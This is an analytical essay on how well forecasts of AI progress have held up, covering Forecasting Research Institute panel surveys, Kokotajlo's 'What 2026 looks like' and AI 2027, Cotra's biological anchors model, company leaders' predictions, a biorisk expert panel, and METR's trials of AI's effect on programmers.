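The Institute corrected its paper in November 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the Institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas the Institute can count votes and pay for accuracy. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, which each had other support. That seems fair, and titotal largely accepts it. But this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, and someone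 who wants to know what experts believe needs a direct answer. As titotal suggests, the Institute could first ask panellists for their own probabilities and then add a question that it can score.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objects that panellists could not choose anything slower than the "slow" scenario, in which household robots load dishwashers in some homes by 2030. An expert who expected AI to stall would still have had to choose "slow". This matters for later waves, where the Institute used slow and rapid scenarios to ask about risk.

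### Why forecasts of AI's impact rose

In wave 8, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a wave 1 question for the first time. It asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 ("of the century") and agriculture is at 9 ("of the millennium"). The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average levels expected by those who answered both times.

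| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of members can't explain these rises, because each figure compares the same people. But people leaving the panel could still limit how widely the result applies, since those who stay for eight surveys may follow AI news more closely. The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of the number who took part in the first three waves.

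Individual forecasts changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Those 11% had seen the same nine months of AI news as everyone else, so some of the movement is probably noise. If the changes follow a bell curve, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Chance would then typically move the superforecasters' average by at least 0.12 levels, so their rise of 0.39 is unlikely to be luck. But the difference between their rise and the experts' is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it isn't safe to conclude that superforecasters revised more.

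The superforecasters may have imitated the experts. The Institute publishes each wave's results, and the superforecasters ended up at 7.89, almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier. The Institute also settles some questions by panellists' own later answers, which gives members a reason to find out what the others think. However, the experts also moved up, away from the superforecasters, so the two groups weren't simply moving toward each other.

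Learning fits the evidence better. By the spring, several of the panel's own forecasts had failed, all because they were too low. Superforecasters had started with lower expectations, so they had more to correct. The public, who probably paid less attention, hardly changed their forecasts. The Institute could test this explanation by checking whether the people whose short-run forecasts were furthest off revised the most.

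### What the new dates imply

Wave 8 respondents also forecast when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Because these forecasts all come from one wave, they don't show that any group changed its mind, but they can be used to check whether the experts' forecasts are consistent with one another.

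1. The record was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.18 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months.
2. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.23 doublings. At the same pace, AI would get there in the autumn of 2027.
3. If it gets there at the very start of 2030 instead, each doubling will take about 29 months, four times as long.

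The experts' medians therefore imply a sharp slowdown beginning within months. The superforecasters' date implies a milder slowdown, with each doubling taking 10 to 20 months. The experts' medians on the two questions may come from different people, and a slowdown could still happen. But many experts seem to have adjusted their near-term forecasts to the latest results without considering what the same pace would mean a year later.

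The dates for AGI also need to be read carefully. The Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Asking for the chance of a majority avoids the worst of the earlier confusion. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

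Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts give that an 80% chance, so their median of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by then. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, which is halfway between their median and their 75% date of 2065, or around 2057. A government that read 2050 as the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving would be about seven years too early.

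The superforecasters' earlier date is still notable because superforecasters were the more sceptical group on AI in 2022. But the three-year gap is small compared with the disagreement among the experts, and the 2022 question used a more demanding definition.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the harm that AI might do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that, if such an event occurs by 2050, it will occur by 2035. This implies an overall chance by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Fifty deaths is a low threshold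 for a technology that could soon help to run power grids and weapons. Panellists most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Institute asked for forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which quotes the experts' unconditional estimates.

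| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | |

Conditional forecasts help a planner tell whether people who give different overall risks disagree about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous fast progress would be, or both. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who accepted the panel's view of the danger but gave rapid progress a 50% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

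They also allow a consistency check. If p is the chance of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, the 2030 figures imply that 1% × p + 0.08% × (1 − p) = 0.3%, so p is about 24%. The 2050 figures give 25%. Including a moderate scenario would lower both numbers, but the close match suggests that the experts' answers are reasonably consistent.

As 2030 approaches, people will also learn which scenario they are in and can then use the forecast for it. A government can use the panel's estimate for rapid progress to judge how much to raise its own estimate of the risk if AI starts to match the best human workers in every field.

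It doesn't show how much risk the government would remove by slowing AI down. Alexander gives the example of a conditional question about how the chance of a stock market crash changes if the Democrats win the next election. If a weakening economy makes both a Democratic win and a crash more likely, then a crash is more likely after a Democratic win even if the election result has no effect on the market.

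The panel's figures could arise in the same way. Suppose a reckless race between AI developers and careful cooperation are equally likely. A race leads to catastrophe 11% of the time and cooperation 1% of the time, whatever the speed of progress. Progress is rapid 90% of the time in a race and 10% of the time under cooperation.

- If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that a race is under way, so the risk is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%.
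- If progress is slow, there is a 10% chance of a race, so the risk is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

These numbers match the panel's for 2100, but in this imaginary world a law that slowed AI without ending the race would save nobody. The gap between the two forecasts could also understate the danger of speed itself, if better safety research made AI progress faster as well as safer.

Panellists seem to think that speed itself matters. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. But nobody asked them how much of the difference between 2% and 10% came from speed and how much from the conditions that would accompany it. The Institute says only that the scenarios help to "partially identify" the extra risk.

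Scoring won't answer this question, because only one scenario can come true and the forecasts for the others can never be checked. The Institute could get closer to an answer by asking about a delay unrelated to how careful developers are. For example, it could ask how much the risk would fall if an earthquake destroyed a major chip factory and set AI back two years.

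## Individual forecasters, detailed scenarios and company leaders

Combining many people's forecasts can give too little weight to the best one. For example, one member of a ten-person panel might understand how a technology is likely to develop and give a milestone an 80% chance, while the other nine know only that such milestones usually come late and each give it 10%. The panel's mean forecast would be 17% and its median 10%. Median answers to different questions may also fail to form a coherent forecast, because each can come from a different person. The standing panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon implied a sharp slowdown that perhaps none of its members expected.

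An individual can avoid both problems by working from a single account of what will lead to what. One correct idea about causes can then produce many correct forecasts, but a mistaken one can make them all wrong, and there are no other forecasters whose errors might offset it.

### Kokotajlo's history of the years to 2026

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) forecast the progress of AI year by year, and was written in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story, as anyone should expect with a story this detailed. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about one in 2,500.

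Many of the technical claims held up. For 2022, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots trained to hold a conversation; for 2023, revenue high enough to repay training costs within about a year; and for 2024, a struggle between the United States and China over chips, which began in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of connected AI components. Developers now build agents much like this. For 2026, he predicted AI assistants that do economically useful work.

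Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded the claims about the first three years.

| Year described | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and included claims as vague as "the hype is building", so other people might grade differently. Spicer lists the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive hits. But in an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) treats it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

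Kokotajlo agreed with Collier about the largest errors. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all were delayed and the shortage got worse. He had also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate territories, one of them built by Mormons. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", although he is unsure how much covert propaganda exists.

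Kokotajlo's hits and misses give some support to the case for causal models. He started from programs that predict text and kept asking what the obvious next step was. Developers could train such a program to write text, then let it write notes to itself, then have several copies check one another's work. He got the sequence right this way, though he says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He had no comparable model of politics and mostly assumed that technology companies would keep policing speech as they did in 2021, but several stopped.

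A correct forecast can rest on the wrong mechanism. Kokotajlo was right about when AI agents would arrive, but he thought developers would create them by training language models on games. Developers later trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead. Kokotajlo had not considered how expensive it would be for a language model to process video games, or how little money companies would make from it. Someone who had invested in game-playing AI because of his essay would have been disappointed. He also expected AI to match human experts at the negotiating game Diplomacy in 2025, but an AI called Cicero already played it well in 2022.

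### AI 2027 and its "pace of progress"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method for a more dramatic scenario, *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They included many numbers so that readers could check the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of its authors, measure progress by comparing speeds. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The valuation of the leading AI company shows how this works:

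1. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out.
2. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later.
3. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months after publication.
4. The pace is therefore about 2.5/6, or 0.42.

This rough calculation comes close to the authors' own figure of 44%, which one of them gave in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts. That author added that valuation had since caught up with the scenario. Private companies get new valuations only when they sell shares, so this measure can stay the same for months and then jump.

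Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, was far behind. It rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with the scenario's prediction of 85%.

The overall figure depends a good deal on how the authors combine the predictions. Averaging within categories first gives 58–66%, while treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecast for METR's time horizon has two grades because the published graph contained an error. Its pace is 1.04 against the model that the authors meant to use and 0.66 against the published graph.

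They have updated the grade several times since.

| Date of grading | Pace compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% |
| July 2026 | About 75%, from a preliminary analysis |
| August 2026 | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead on one measure, AI's effect on the speed of AI research |

Part of the rise may come from changes in what the authors counted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August grading, leaves out the mid-2025 test scores, which included the slow result on SWE-bench Verified. Dropping old items makes sense for judging the current speed, but the 65% and 70–90% figures therefore cover different predictions. The August grading also lists two clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and a survey measure of public interest in AI had not risen.

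The November figure depends on an outside estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. However, METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would be much smaller and the scenario might still be ahead of actual progress.

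Lifland and Kokotajlo had an incentive to grade their own predictions generously, but there is little sign that they did, since they used the lower of their overall figures as the headline. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outsider, found a smaller gap, with reality only about a month behind in the autumn of 2025. The predictions it checked were for August, about five months after publication, so five months of predicted progress took about six months, a pace of about 83%.

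### A most likely path is not a median

AI 2027 centers on 2027 because that was its authors' modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians were later, and they never claimed a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

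The scenario has full coding automation about 21 months after publication. The model behind it gave a later median date for a "superhuman coder", December 2028, which was roughly 44 months after publication. Lifland's own median was 2030, roughly 63 months after. If those medians had been right, progress should have averaged only a third to a half of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, AI has moved more slowly than the scenario but faster than either median implied.

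These forecasters' dates have also moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland wrote that his old median of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked better than the model's 2028. By November, he and his co-authors thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported. A reader who relied on this group's forecasts would have had very different plans in August and November.

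### How biological anchors turned computing into a date

Cotra (2020) took a more mathematical approach in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimating when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her proxy for that date was the year when somebody could afford enough computing to train such a system, as she explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview.

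Cotra first estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used several comparisons with biology, which gave the "biological anchors" model its name. One started from the computing power of the human brain, and another from all the calculation done by animals' brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90% of the probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

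She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. They could spend more money, buy cheaper chips, or find better training methods that achieve the same result with less computing. Multiplying the three yearly improvements gives the growth in "effective" computing. If that grows by a factor of g each year, and training transformative AI takes R times as much as the largest training run so far, the wait in years is

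log R / log g

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The post compares the growth Cotra expected with later measurements that John Crox collected from Epoch AI in 2025. Putting those figures into the formula gives the following dates.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computing | Wait from 2020 | Date |
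|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecasts | 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| Only the rate of better methods corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| All rates corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 2032 |

The real model gave later dates, centred on the 2050s, because it used a wide range of estimates for the computing required and a more complicated pattern of growth. But the table shows that the error came from the estimate of how fast training methods would improve. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. When Crox put the corrected rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

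Even if the required computing were a thousand times larger than Cotra thought, the date would be only about three years later at the actual rate of growth. But critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors, which do look strange.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on training methods. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a lower rate because she thought progress would be slower on a less clearly defined task. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers had not yet made the easy improvements.

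Kokotajlo's essay contained a similar error because he based his efficiency forecasts on Cotra's, which shows that individual forecasters can share mistakes as panel members can. He expected better methods to cut the computing needed to train a large model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. If methods improved threefold each year, the actual reduction would be about 240-fold.

### Cotra's revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast.

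One reader of Astral Codex Ten concluded from this that Cotra had perhaps unintentionally chosen inputs that led to a respectable date, and would have adjusted something else if she had known the true rate of progress in training methods. The reader pointed out that in 2022 she found about five ways to move her forecast earlier, none of which was simply to raise that rate. Alexander replied that the study she used was the only suitable one at the time, and that her forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's result up.

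Alexander's reply is convincing about that input. In the simplified formula, using the study's 68% without any reduction gives a date of about 2038. The reply is less convincing about the model as a whole, because the 2022 changes show how much room the other inputs left for judgement. Nobody can settle what influenced Cotra, but anyone could have changed the inputs one at a time in 2020 to see how far the date moved. The formula shows that the growth rates deserved more attention than the anchors.

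It is also too early to say that Cotra's forecast of the 2050s was wrong, because transformative AI, as she defined it, has not arrived. The measured inputs were wrong, and correcting them gives a much earlier date, but the model may have other errors that nobody can see yet.

### Company leaders

Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, suggests that readers should have taken "in six months" to mean six to 18 months.

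*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection by Jessica Taylor, gives a worse impression, because most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor evaluated were too optimistic about what AI would be able to do. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor marks as mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false too, at least in any sense that matters, because the number of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it did.

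The two reviews disagree partly because they sample different forecasts. Todd compares leaders' forecasts with surveys in which everyone on a panel gets the same question. Taylor chooses notable statements, and points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

Scoring forecasts by deadline also treats a near miss like a complete failure. In 2024 one of Taylor's forecasters gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. Someone who agreed with the median AI researcher that this would take about 30 years would have given 2025 a chance of around 2% and scored 0.0004. OpenAI's solution came in September 2026, so Taylor's forecaster was much closer on the timing despite having a far worse score.

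Todd's rule is hard to apply to longer forecasts because it can be read in two ways. If something expected in six months takes up to 18, it arrives up to a year late, but it also takes up to three times as long as expected. In early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within about five years. Adding a year to that forecast gives 2031 at the latest, while tripling the wait gives a date as late as 2040. We can't tell from Todd's short-run evidence which correction is right.

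Company leaders see unreleased models, test results and training plans months before outsiders do. METR used data from inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI had accelerated the company's research, and the result surprised even the *AI 2027* forecasters. An executive who had seen those data earlier could have made a better forecast than they did. This advantage should be largest for forecasts about the next model or two and much smaller for events that depend on research nobody has done yet.

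Leaders also benefit when people believe their forecasts of rapid progress, which can attract investors and staff and make the company seem important to governments. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is three years away if private evidence supports the claim, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The announcement is only 1.5 times as likely when the evidence supports it, so a listener who thought there was a 50% chance of such evidence should move to 60%. An announcement that goes against the company's interests, such as a delay to a product it has advertised, deserves more weight.

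Precise statements would make these forecasts easier to judge. Anthropic has said officially that it expects powerful AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at about 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticized it for not naming intermediate milestones that people could have checked.

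### Picking winners after the event

People remember Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it came true, which makes it hard to tell whether its accuracy reflects skill or luck. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right, so about 31 of them will have perfect records. We would expect only about one of those 31 to get the next five right as well.

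A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 forecasters are skilled and answer each question correctly 80% of the time.

1. A skilled forecaster has a 0.8⁵ chance of a perfect score on five questions, or about 33%. That produces between six and seven skilled people with perfect records.
2. The other 980 produce about 31 more by luck.
3. Someone with a perfect record therefore has about an 18% chance of being skilled, compared with 2% before anyone answered.
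4. After ten questions, about two skilled people and one lucky one still have perfect records, so the chance rises to about 69%.

Kokotajlo's essay is better evidence of forecasting skill than five correctly called coin tosses, because it contained dozens of claims, many of them unusual for 2021. But the claims are not independent, because many follow from the idea that larger language models would become useful. One good judgement could therefore account for much of the essay's success. Nobody knows how many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and have been forgotten.

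A better test is whether a planner could have chosen these forecasters beforehand. In 2020 a careful planner would probably have chosen Cotra. Her report was more than 200 pages long, showed its assumptions and let readers change them, and it became the leading forecast of its kind. It was perhaps the easiest choice to justify of all the forecasts discussed here, yet the date it forecast now looks about 20 years too late. Because the report showed its assumptions, critics could later find the faulty input and correct it.

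There was much less reason to choose Kokotajlo's essay in August 2021, since many bad forecasts are as specific as his was. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) also made specific claims, and *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* marks as wrong the essay's forecast that open-source AI would fade. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published, before most of the story could come true. This was an early sign in his favour because it shows that some insiders valued his thinking, though companies also hire people whose forecasts are poor.

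By April 2025, a planner had better reasons to take *AI 2027* seriously, even before its own predictions could be checked. Three years of the earlier essay's predictions had already played out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Lifland also ranked first on a forecasting platform run by RAND, a research organisation. Both facts support the forecasters' judgement about the near future more than their account of superintelligence, which no earlier record had tested.

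A planner could easily identify company leaders in advance by their jobs, but still had to choose between Musk's forecasts and Amodei's, or between Amodei's forecast about code and a more cautious one from someone else. The correction of six to 18 months came only after the outcomes were known.

### What forecasts registered in advance show

Luck matters less when the same person publishes forecasts regularly and scores all of them. Cotra has done this since AI Digest's December 2024 survey, in which she came third. She made a new set of forecasts in January 2026.

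One of Cotra's forecasts was for METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The record was then about five hours. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low and expected over 100, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

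She traced the error to her choice of trend. Extending different periods from the same starting point gives very different answers:

| Period used | Time for the horizon to double | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had relied mostly on the longest period and adjusted upward a little. Todd made a similar compromise between the old trend and the new one. The new estimate of 100 hours may never get a proper score, because METR has few tasks that long and Cotra, who now works there, doubts it can build enough in time.

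She also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, giving five an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, five of the ten should happen by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports progress as of 13 August. AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a simple but playable game from a short prompt. It had also proved results that seemed good enough for a leading mathematics journal, though some readers doubted that it could write the paper. It had not organised a wedding, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

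Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted, but that depends on how she counts the doubtful cases. At a rate of four successes in seven months, there would be between six and seven by December, about 30% more than the five she expected. If only the two clear successes count, the same calculation gives between three and four, fewer than she expected.

Todd's formal forecasts for the standing panel were bolder than the median, but he still expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026, about a third of the best score in September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. By his count, the outcomes of three of his five panel forecasts fell within the ranges he gave. These ranges are supposed to contain half of the outcomes, so this result doesn't suggest that he was overconfident.

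These records are short, but they are modest evidence in favor of individual forecasters. Cotra and Todd did better than most people who answered the same questions, and both worked out why they had been wrong and changed their methods. But they still underestimated revenue or progress in mathematics when almost everyone else did.

Individuals also learn from the same events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's November report led many people to reconsider their dates, though many sceptics did not change their views. It also covers new forecasts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the *AI 2027* team. A planner who treats each of these revisions as separate evidence may mostly be counting METR's report several times.

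## Expert forecasts of biological risk and of AI's effect on programmers

Most of the forecasts so far have been about what AI itself will be able to do. Governments and employers also want to know how much AI will change what people can do, such as how much faster programmers will work or how much easier it will be to cause an epidemic. In July 2025, two groups of researchers published specialists' forecasts on these subjects, for which there had been few relevant measurements. The specialists underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other.

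### The biological-risk panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. (An LLM is a large language model.) Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Some came from leading university laboratories, and others from think tanks or workshops on AI and biosecurity, so the group may have overrepresented people already worried about the subject.

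The Institute asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how the answer would change under thirteen assumptions about AI's abilities, and under others about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
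| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Test-takers solve problems that come up in virology experiments. The safeguards are AI companies' measures to stop users from bypassing their models' safety rules, and laws that make suppliers of genetic material screen customers and orders. The experts expected the safeguards to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk, or about nine-tenths.

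Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then measured how well AI did on the test. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey, so those forecasts were at least five years too late.

### A trial with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, which developed the time-horizon measure. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do their normal work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

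1. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
2. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether to allow AI.
3. The programmer did the task and reported how long it took. If AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked, or none.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

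| Source | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economists' forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists' forecast implies that a two-hour task would take about 73 minutes with AI, while the measured result implies 143 minutes. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had so few programmers, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from the speedup the experts expected. They had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, so they had some reason to take care.

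The programmers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, both with and without AI. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise. Programmers find out every day how long tasks take, but they almost never do the same task both with and without AI, so ordinary work gives them little feedback on how AI affects their speed. That may be why their estimate of its effect hardly changed after the trial.

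Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. The projects were also large and complicated, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

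### METR's later measurements

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones used newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% reduction for the whole sample.

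METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the programmer holds back the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

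AI was probably speeding up programmers by late 2025, but nobody knows by how much. The first trial's result still holds for experienced people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but within months it was out of date as a general claim about AI's effect on programmers.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that prevents people from choosing their tasks (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). It randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared two models and had no group working without AI, so its result can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown.

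Evidence from inside AI companies points to large gains, but it doesn't come from randomised trials. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with this calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led many forecasters to revise their dates, concerns a whole company's progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the assessment's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the test scores.

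### Three meanings of a speed-up

Workers' estimates of AI's effect are much higher than the trials' results. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew that participants in the first trial had overestimated AI's help.

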